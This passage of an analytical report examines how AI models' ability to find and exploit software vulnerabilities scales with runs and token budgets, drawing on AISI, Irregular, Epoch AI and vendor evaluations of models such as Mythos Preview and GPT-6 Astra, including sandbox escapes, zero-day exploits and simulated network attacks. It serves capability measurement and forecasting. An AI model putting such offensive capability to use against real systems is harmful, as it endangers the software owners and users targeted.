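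The probability of finding a flaw can be zero because of the scaffold, even if the model could have recognised the flaw. The Pillow study contains clear examples. People later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in the version that Wu and colleagues had scanned. Five were in places that the scanner passed to the model. A typical scan reported one of these five, and the ten scans together reported four, so repetition helped a great deal. The other 16 never reached the model, in many cases because the scanner had no rule for that type of flaw. More scans would not have found them, but new rules might have.

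Other cases are harder to classify. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested recent models on flaws in business logic, which cause no crash. The models failed to solve seven of the ten tasks, even with higher limits on time and money than in the main test. In *HoF-Bench*, all ten models missed 11 of the 95 flaws on all four passes, even with extra background on the code. After 40 misses, the average chance of finding each of these flaws could still be as high as 7% per pass, because 0.93^40 ≈ 5%.

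After n failed runs in a row, we can rule out only success probabilities above about 3/n per run, at 95% confidence. Showing that an older model has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a flaw therefore takes about 3,000 failed runs, and no number of failures can show that the chance is zero. At $20 a run, a flaw with a one-in-a-million chance of being found would cost $20 million on average to find, which is finite but more than almost any buyer would pay. The claim that earlier models "couldn't" find a flaw is therefore much easier to test if it specifies a budget.

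In practice, a better model's chance of success will rise by a larger factor for some flaws than for others. Suppose finding one flaw takes ten correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right half the time. It succeeds in about one run in 1,000. A better model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 35% of runs, roughly 350 times as often. For a flaw that takes a single step, the same improvement raises the chance only from 50% to 90%. Steady progress on each step could therefore look like a sudden new ability to find the hardest flaws, even though the chance of finding them was never zero.

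When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers for reactions to their fuzzing laws in 2020, Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, and that better ways of generating inputs can cut the cost "by orders of magnitude". Others agreed that a better fuzzer was a wiser investment than more machines.

Rising totals can't show which kind of improvement took place. If the searches behind Epoch AI's 3.6-fold rise in severe vulnerabilities had the same exponent as the bounty crowd's, 0.6, that rise would take about 8.5 times the effort (8.5^0.6 ≈ 3.6). The increase could come from three times as many runs with a model about three times as good, or from many other combinations.

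Looking at which flaws each model finds is more informative. If a new model only makes the search cheaper, an older model should eventually find the same flaws if run often enough. If the new model has a new ability, the older model's curve should level off before it has found all of them.

Even then, a new model may find new flaws just because it differs from older models, without being better than them. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, the models together found 265 confirmed flaws, while the best single configuration found 160 in two runs. Thirty-eight of the flaws were each found by only one model. *PROBE* (2026), a test built from 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed, found that AI agents tend to agree with one another about where the bugs are, but not with the maintainers. Each p_i therefore depends on the searcher as well as the flaw. A fair test would compare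 the new model with a mixture of older ones.

Wu and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison. They gave the same 8,115 places in Pillow to other models, including GPT-5.5, which cost about $900 for a single scan. One scan with GPT-5-mini, a smaller and less expensive model, covered 78% of what GPT-5.5 reported. Ten scans covered 97% to 99% of what GPT-5.5 and two newer models each reported, missing at most four findings from any of them. But the findings were unconfirmed, and the scanner's rules had already determined which places every model examined.

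## Does letting a model work longer keep paying off?

The yield curves above come from adding more runs. A buyer can also spend more on each run, so that the agent reads more code and tests more guesses before it stops. If finding a flaw takes 30 million tokens, an agent limited to 10 million per run will miss it no matter how many runs the buyer pays for. But an agent can also use up a long run on a wrong idea that it would not have had in a fresh one.

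In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones on tasks outside security. They split a fixed number of tokens among one, two, five or ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ten short runs sharing 10 million tokens solved 72% of tasks, while one long run with the same total solved 66%. Below roughly 5 million tokens in total, the single long run did better, because a tenth of the budget was too little to make much progress on a task. On a set of hard maths problems, the three newest models did better with one long run even at 10 million tokens.

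### Fifty million tokens per attempt

Security tests used to stop agents early because extra tokens rarely helped. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), for example, one model regularly ran out of tokens, but simulations suggested that a limit of 5 million would have barely improved its success rate.

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, tried much larger budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the agent's earlier work so that it could continue after reaching the limit on how much text a model can process at once. AISI's tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the agent breaks into a small prepared system to retrieve hidden text.

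AISI found that success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of all the tasks. AISI warned that its samples were too small to give precise success rates. Its average run cost around $10, and its most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to nearly $100.

As with Böhme and Falk's fuzzing law, each further gain of the same size requires doubling the compute, so the amount needed grows quickly. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

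One likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time an expert needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions, while a week-long task would take billions. Each increase in the token budget therefore makes some longer tasks feasible.

Newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and report that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. But they counted a model as still improving if a tenfold increase in tokens would add as little as one percentage point, a gain few buyers would think worth the money.

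### When to stop a run

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes judging such tests by cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. In one of Irregular's challenges, a run cost $3.81 on average and succeeded 1.7% of the time, so the cost per success was $224. In another, a run cost $40.18 on average and succeeded 4.16% of the time, so the cost per success was $965. Successful runs in that second challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because a run stops when it succeeds, while a failing run continues to the limit. The 4.16% rate could mean one success in 24 runs, so these estimates may be very imprecise.

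This example, with invented numbers, shows how the limit affects the cost. An agent makes 100 attempts at one task. One succeeds after spending $2, nine after $5, 20 after $10, five after $20 and two after $40. The other 63 never succeed and spend the full limit.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total spend | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| $5 | 10 | $497 | $50 |
| $10 | 30 | $947 | $32 |
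| $20 | 35 | $1,647 | $47 |
| $40 | 37 | $2,947 | $80 |

A $2 limit stops nearly every run before it could have succeeded, and under a $40 limit most of the money goes to runs that are stuck. Raising the limit from $10 to $20 buys five more successes for $700, or $140 each, while spending that $700 on new $10 runs would buy about 22 successes. Longer runs would still be worth paying for if the buyer wanted a flaw that takes more than $10 to find.

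AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise on their difficult tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gives an example of the rise. On Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, raising the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its success rate from 76% to 86% and its cost per success from $1.03 to $1.45. Each additional success cost about $4.60. On a defensive task, investigating an intrusion from security logs, doubling the same model's limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

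The scaffold also affects whether a long run is worth the money. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 200 runs in which agents had to find a flaw in real C or C++ code and make the program crash. The agents knew where input entered the program but not what the flaw was. With the same model, one agent succeeded on all ten tasks for $8.58 in total, while another succeeded on five for $49.34. Failed runs tend to last longer, which explains part of the difference. But the more expensive agent also discarded older parts of its history, which may have forced it to repeat its analysis. Each agent tried each task only once in each set-up, so the exact gap is uncertain.

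### Simulated networks and the pace of progress

AISI also tested longer attacks in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Progress again rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, and AISI saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. On the industrial system, however, the most recent models completed only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average.

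On the company network, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and AISI later reported an average of 16 with 100 million, a gain of about 1.9 steps per doubling of tokens. If that trend continued, completing the remaining 16 of the attack's 32 steps would take almost nine more doublings, or about 38 billion tokens. This is a rough estimate because some steps are harder than others. Mythos Preview, a better model, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens and sometimes finished the attack, which the trend suggests would take Opus 4.6 far more tokens.

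The later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving on this network at 100 million tokens, but the oldest and the newest had levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability. The newest, a later version of Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. That made them easier to attack than real networks, but the difference matters less for vulnerability discovery, because someone searching a private copy of a program can also keep trying undetected.

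Since newer models make better use of extra tokens, the budget also changes how fast AI appears to improve. AISI measures this with a cyber time horizon, which is how long a task can take an expert and still be completed by a model 80% of the time. For the best current models, AISI estimated about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the horizon's doubling time as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at lower budgets. These figures apply only to AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, not to the simulated networks or searches for zero-days.

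The 14-hour estimate is longer than any task AISI had described in this set. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that the longest takes an expert 12 hours and that only six take eight hours or more. It adds that, without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded too often for it to calculate their time horizons. The estimates at 50 million tokens must therefore depend heavily on the curve AISI fitted to its data. It is much more certain that larger budgets raise the time horizon than that the horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days.

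Small test budgets could explain part of the surprise in 2026. Someone who tracked models' progress in tests with 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated what they could do with 20 times as many. AISI warns that people who treat a model's ability as a single score "will keep being surprised by what these systems can do".

### Ten flaws that resisted a larger budget

Extra budget helped much less in *Discovery or Memorization?*, the October 2026 test of business-logic flaws. Its 132 flaws come from real applications that fail to enforce their own rules about who may do what. In one, a user with read-only access could create a token with administrator powers.

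The researchers took ten flaws that six AI systems had failed to find within 20 minutes and $5. They raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50 and added two newer models. The AI providers' safeguards blocked 21 of the 160 planned attempts. Eight of the remaining 139 succeeded, finding three of the ten flaws.

Five of the eight successes finished within the old limits, so they came from a newer model or from another attempt. Only three, about 2% of the attempts that ran, needed the extra budget.

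This was a harsh test because the researchers deliberately chose flaws that every system had missed. Some runs also hit the time limit long before they had spent $50. GPT-5.6 Sol spent an hour and $27.62 on Grav, a program for building websites, and tested several ideas about passwords and login sessions without finding the flaw. On n8n, which automates office tasks, it spent $13.18 before time ran out, partly on trying 10,000 ID numbers. Longer runs might have found more, but these two weren't close to finding the flaws.

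In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the agent has a known target, and finding a password or gaining access to a new machine often shows it what to try next. An agent looking for a business-logic flaw first has to work out which rule the application is supposed to enforce. In the main test of all 132 flaws, the most common problem was failing to infer that rule, which accounted for 35% of failed attempts. More tokens let an agent test more guesses, but that doesn't help if none of them concerns the right rule.

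Feedback also helps in other fields. McFadyen and colleagues let models try questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, several times. The extra tries raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. AddressSanitizer provides this kind of feedback in searches for memory errors, so longer runs will probably help more there than in searches for broken access rules.

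### From puzzles to unknown flaws

Even for memory errors, success on puzzles is only indirect evidence about zero-days. A puzzle always has a solution, but most files in a real program may contain no serious flaw, and a longer limit raises the cost of searching every one.

If only one target in 20 in the invented example above contained a flaw, the agent would have to search 2,000 targets to make the same 100 attempts at a real flaw. With a $10 limit, each success would cost about $665 instead of $32. Raising the limit to $20 would find five more flaws at about $3,900 each, because 1,900 runs would spend up to twice as much on code without a flaw. An agent that gives up early on unpromising code would reduce this cost, but it might give up on a file that contains a flaw.

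A model tested on known flaws may also remember the answer from its training. *Discovery or Memorization?* normally hid the names of the applications. When it restored the names for 20 flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%, although the agents received no description of the flaws. Knowing the name can help an agent recall an old flaw or understand the program, but both kinds of help would be less useful in unfamiliar software.

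Finding a real zero-day is direct evidence of ability, but the results are hard to compare. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that they depend on the choice of system, the tools and luck, and that nobody can fairly repeat the search once the flaw is public.

Irregular built FrontierCyber to combine real systems with repeatable tests. Models attack current phones, databases and other software from a fixed starting point, with a fixed goal and no planted flaws. The models have already found previously unknown vulnerabilities. AISI has run a similar test on a simulated network with no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two GPT-6 models solved it in every completed run. Running tests like these at several budgets would show much more directly whether longer runs keep finding unknown flaws.

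## Did the models of 2026 break the trend, and had anyone predicted it?

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks a leading model could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April, and AISI found that both did substantially better than either rate implied.

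By that measure the models did break the trend. It is harder to say by how much, because they did so well that AISI's tests could no longer measure them properly.

### How AISI estimates a doubling time

AISI uses its capture-the-flag tasks to calculate a model's cyber time horizon. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. Each model then attempts the tasks, using at most 2.5 million tokens on each. Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take experts longer, so AISI can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate would fall to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

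AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. Its two doubling times lead to very different horizons after two years. A 16-minute horizon would reach about two hours if it doubled every eight months, and about nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Other groups found fast growth before April. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a similar study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in the study were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, so Mythos Preview did not affect the result. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that tests models on software engineering. Including Mythos Preview shortened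 this only to 4.0 months, which suggests the model was less exceptional at general software work than at hacking.

AISI's February estimate didn't depend on any single model. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimates for the newest models are much weaker, because they depend on the six longest tasks, and AISI has timed few experts on those. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time and, once AISI removed the token limit, solved the sixth every time too.

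To find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, AISI needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and even its longest tasks were too easy for these two models. AISI could tell that both were above the trend, but not whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The token limit also adds uncertainty, because newer models gain more from larger token budgets.

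AISI also measured the jump on the simulated networks. In its first evaluation, Mythos Preview could not complete the attack on the industrial control system. A later checkpoint (a version saved further into the model's development) completed it in three of ten attempts. That checkpoint also finished the 32-step attack on the company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the checkpoint is better than GPT-5.5 at this attack. But the change between checkpoints shows that some of the progress happened within a single named model, so the size of the jump depends on which version people tested.

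### Seven months ahead of schedule

Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It merged its fifteen or so benchmarks into one index, which lets it compare models that weren't all run on the same tests. Scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of that line, by about three months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5.

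Both models were therefore probably ahead of the trend, but how far ahead is uncertain. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, a seven-month lead would make Mythos Preview about 2.8 times as capable as expected, compared with 1.8 times at the eight-month doubling time. With the 4.7-month figure, the low and high ends of the interval for that lead give 1.6 and 6.8 times. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI's index doesn't measure task length.

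The index also helps explain why people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI found that the two performed similarly. Epoch AI points out that some tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. Many older benchmarks were also so easy for both models that they couldn't show a difference.

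Most of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few harder tests, including AISI's networks and two benchmarks that appeared after the announcement. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some of them. On one, it set the maximum at 65% because many of the vulnerabilities probably can't be exploited in the way the test requires, but it found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

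Epoch AI's only measure of discovery was its count of severe flaws, which covers 17 large suppliers and four open-source organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Flaws take time to reach the public record, so some of those counted in April probably came from searches that began before the announcement.

Spending rose at the same time, because OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to Anthropic's credits. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI later said that better tools had almost certainly caused some of the increase, but that growing interest in looking for bugs may also have contributed. It also raised its figure for the monthly record before Mythos Preview from about 440 severe flaws to about 490. That revision is far too small to explain the spike, but it shows that the baseline can change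 later. Reporting habits also differ. Linux, for example, began assigning CVEs to thousands of older bug fixes after it gained the authority to issue them in 2024 (Epoch AI, 2026).

Companies with access to Mythos Preview gave mixed evidence about how well it finds flaws. Amazon's cloud division said the model was better than earlier ones and had helped improve some of Amazon's best-tested code. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but that included OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems in curl than other AI scanners already had.

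Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was on a fixed budget. It thought the advantage was more in producing fewer false reports and judging which flaws were serious. That could still save a lot of money. If real flaws rose from one in five reports to nine in ten, the cost of human checking per confirmed flaw would fall by more than three quarters, even if the model found no more flaws.

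### From two exploits to 181

The most striking evidence of a jump is the Firefox test, in which Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test used known flaws and left out the browser sandbox, so it did not measure whether the models could find new flaws or break into a complete browser.

The number of successes is also weak evidence of how many different flaws the model could exploit. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, examines a test in Anthropic's system card, the safety document published with the model. Two bugs accounted for most of Mythos Preview's successes in that test. On the other 48 categories of bug, its success rate was about 4%, which the post argues is no better than that of the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 had picked out the same two bugs as promising but failed to exploit them. If a few bugs also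 accounted for most of the 181 successes, many of those successes would be repeated exploits of the same bugs.

Two broader benchmarks suggest that the improvement was real but smaller than the Firefox figures imply. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on both. Academic researchers built the benchmarks, but Anthropic ran the Claude models itself.

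ExploitGym contains 898 patched flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome's JavaScript engine V8 and other software. A model receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to run code it shouldn't be able to run. Some of the usual defences are switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including exploits that used a different flaw from the intended one, the totals are 226 and 36. Mythos Preview was about six to ten times as successful, compared with about 90 times in Firefox. It did better than Opus 4.6 on all three kinds of software, so a couple of easy bugs can't explain the gain.

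ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8 and leaves more of the defences on. It checks for 16 abilities on the way to arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any code in the affected process. Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw with the standard scaffold, though one did so on two flaws with its own scaffold. The ExploitBench researchers checked Anthropic's results and transcripts. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, wrote that Mythos Preview had carried out an attack plan that he and another expert had considered and dismissed as too complex.

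Anthropic's test on projects from OSS-Fuzz comes closer to measuring discovery, because the models had to find the flaws themselves. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and only Mythos Preview reached the fifth and most severe level, which it did on ten targets.

Mythos Preview reached the fifth level ten times and the older models never did. This may reflect a new ability, or the older models may only have been too unreliable to show it in one run per target. Even after 7,000 runs without a success, their true rate could be as high as about one in 2,300. Mythos Preview's rate was one in 700, so the result is good evidence that it was at least about three times as likely to reach the fifth level. The advantage could be far larger, but finding out would take many more runs of the older models.

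### Ten steps in a row

Steady progress can produce sudden jumps like these when every step of a long task has to go right. The table shows the earlier example of a ten-step task at more levels of reliability.

| Success on each step | Success on all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Someone making 100 attempts with each model would see about one success from the model that gets each step right 60% of the time and three from the model at 70%, and might conclude that AI couldn't do the task. Two models later, at 90% per step, there would be 35 successes, although each model had improved on the last by the same 10 percentage points per step.

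The Firefox figures would fit this pattern. If each model made 300 attempts and an exploit took ten steps, Opus 4.6's two successes would imply about 61% reliability per step, and Mythos Preview's 181 would imply about 95%. That is a big improvement, but far smaller than the 90-fold difference in finished exploits. The number of steps is a guess, though, and real agents can often retry a failed step.

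Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on both short and long tasks. On short tasks, average success rose from 94% to 100% in network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but barely changed in evading detection, from 51% to 52%. On CyScenarioBench, where the model has to carry out a long operation from start to finish, success more than doubled, from 27% to 59%. Small gains on short tasks accompanied a large gain on long ones, as the arithmetic predicts. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains on short tasks may have been larger than they look.

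The ExploitBench results fit the idea of even progress less well. Every model could trigger the flaws, and models from Opus 4.6 onward made some progress inside V8's sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. Its advantage was therefore concentrated at one barrier. Escaping the sandbox may take many small steps, in which case gradual progress could still explain the jump.

In either case, partial successes would have been a better warning than finished exploits. A forecaster who saw Opus 4.6 working inside the sandbox in February would have had reason to expect a later model to escape it. Nobody could have seen this on ExploitBench at the time, because it came out after Mythos Preview.

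### Did the faster pace last?

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, the trend would have reached its level in about November 2026. The trend would have caught up if progress had paused after April, but later results show AI companies moving further ahead of it.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. It scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI considered this a modest improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 59%, about twice as high as Mythos Preview. OpenAI was already describing GPT-6 Astra's abilities on 1 September, two months before the old trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level. CyScenarioBench has only about ten scenarios, but other tests show the same pattern.

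GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898, or 17.5%, though the two companies may not have used the same limits. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on Irregular's FrontierCyber, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database and one in a browser's JavaScript engine.

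OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the old flaws during training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. noze reports that the model scored 39.0% on that version, and treats the drop from 100% as a sign of how little the original score meant. Memorised exploits could explain part of the drop, but so could the choice of flaws. The original benchmark used flaws that people knew or strongly suspected could lead to code execution, while OpenAI chose recent flaws of high severity, some of which may be much harder or even impossible to exploit. GPT-6 Astra also used two zero-days during the test, which it can't have remembered from public reports.

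OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only in February. In expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. But Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither OpenAI model solved any of its "Elite" challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". Their methods also differed, as experts led OpenAI's tests while Irregular gave the model fixed objectives.

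The largest apparent jump was on Zero Energy, a simulated network. AISI reported on 1 December that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt to solve it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both GPT-6 models solved it in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores therefore rose from 0% to 100% on Zero Energy, but only from 15% to 38% on FrontierCyber. A test with a single pass mark can make the same improvement look far more abrupt than a test with 226 separate challenges.

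GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. The median time to a solution fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions limit what the result shows about attacks on real companies. They matter less for comparing the models if all of them faced the same setup.

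The faster pace seems to have lasted at least until November. AISI has since estimated doubling times of 67 to 91 days at lower token budgets, well under its February estimate of 4.7 months. It is less clear whether progress has kept accelerating since April, because the tests keep changing as models exhaust them. Most of the autumn evidence also concerns OpenAI's models. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so its results don't show how Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 would perform.

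### What people had predicted

Several people expected something like this before April, but most didn't say when it would happen. Heelan's January prediction of industrial-scale exploit-building has held up best. OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits in November are very close to what he described. Attackers haven't shown anything comparable in public, but Heelan gave no date, so his prediction about them can't be judged yet. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* also got the direction right, but it appeared only a week before Anthropic's announcement.

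AISI's doubling times are easier to check because they are numbers. AISI says its curve isn't a prediction, but anyone who used it as one would have underestimated the pace of progress. The eight-month figure was out of date within three months, and April's models then outpaced February's 4.7-month estimate too. AISI made the February estimate internally and still described it as internal after Mythos Preview came out, so people who relied on the published eight-month figure had more reason to be surprised than AISI's staff.

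In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic made a more cautious prediction about smart contracts. They had found that the amount of money that models could steal in simulation was doubling every 1.1 months, and they expected this growth to level off eventually. By May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that the growth had accelerated to doubling every 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5.

That rate would mean growth of more than 100,000-fold in a year, so it can't last. It is also a poor measure of ability, because the updated test had only 12 contracts and a few valuable ones could dominate the total. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Future models therefore have little room to improve on this test, and the growth will level off even if the models keep getting better.

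| Prediction | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length doubles every 8 months (AISI) | November 2025 | Too slow |
| Growth in simulated thefts levels off eventually (Xiao and colleagues) | 2025 | Had not happened by May; no date given |
| Exploit-building becomes industrial (Heelan) | January 2026 | Right for an AI company, unproven for attackers |
| Task length doubles every 4.7 months (AISI) | February 2026 | Too slow |
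| Models like Mythos Preview become widely available in 6 to 12 months (Cheng and colleagues) | May 2026 | On course, or early |

The last prediction in the table came after the surprise, but it gave a date. Other companies' public models were completing AISI's simulated company network by July, sooner than the six months predicted. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. Whether the strongest models are "widely available" is still debatable, because OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced security abilities.

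Even people who test these models for a living have kept underestimating them. AISI spent five months building a test called Zero Energy, after Mythos Preview had already shown how quickly a test could become too easy. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tried them on it, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

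## Could cheaper or older models have found the same vulnerabilities?

The 2026 models beat the trend mostly in tests of exploits and simulated attacks, rather than the discovery of vulnerabilities. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, two security companies reported that models already on sale could find the same zero-days. If they are right, the main change in April was that someone had paid for the search. But the companies' tests gave the models very different amounts of help.

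### Eight models and one function

AISLE, whose system had found the twelve OpenSSL flaws, ran the most widely quoted test. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, described it in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the single function that contained the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw. The function copied a login credential of up to 400 bytes into a space with 96 bytes left. AISLE told the models that the credential's length came from the network. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight spotted the overflow, including GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

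The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the same eight models. Only GPT-OSS-120B explained the whole flaw, and it suggested essentially the fix OpenBSD had made. Another open-weight model, Kimi K2, explained most of it. The other six missed at least one essential part, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust. AISLE's prompts often included hints, such as advice to consider how numbers wrap around, the step that makes this flaw so hard to see.

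After AISLE published these results, a reader gave GPT-OSS-20B the patched version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the unpatched code, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored perfectly on the unpatched code.

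The main objection to the test is that the models were told where to look and got hints about what to look for. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this point, and a commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flags every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones. Reviewers would get ten real reports and 6,660 false ones. A model would probably flag ordinary functions less often than patched ones, which still look a lot like vulnerable ones, but even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false reports alongside the ten real ones.

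Fort agreed that the results were an upper bound on what these models would do in an autonomous scan. He replied that any good scaffold, including Anthropic's, gives the model small pieces of code anyway. That's true, but when the flaw's location is unknown, the scaffold also has to give the model the pieces without flaws.

### A kernel scan for under $100

AISLE answered the objection with a second test, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. It built nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that gives a model every file in a program. For each file, the model writes a short briefing, looks for bugs, and then reviews its own reports over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence. The scanner never runs the program.

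AISLE first tried the scanner on the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the patched file. Three of the models were also used in the earlier test, so their results from the two tests can be compared.

| Model | Found, function alone | False alarm after patch | Found, whole file | False alarm after patch |
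|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The three models missed the flaw more often when given a whole file to read and several rounds of review (three misses in nine runs instead of none), but they raised fewer false alarms (one instead of four). These are tiny samples. The last column counts only reports of this flaw, so the models may have raised other false alarms in the same file.

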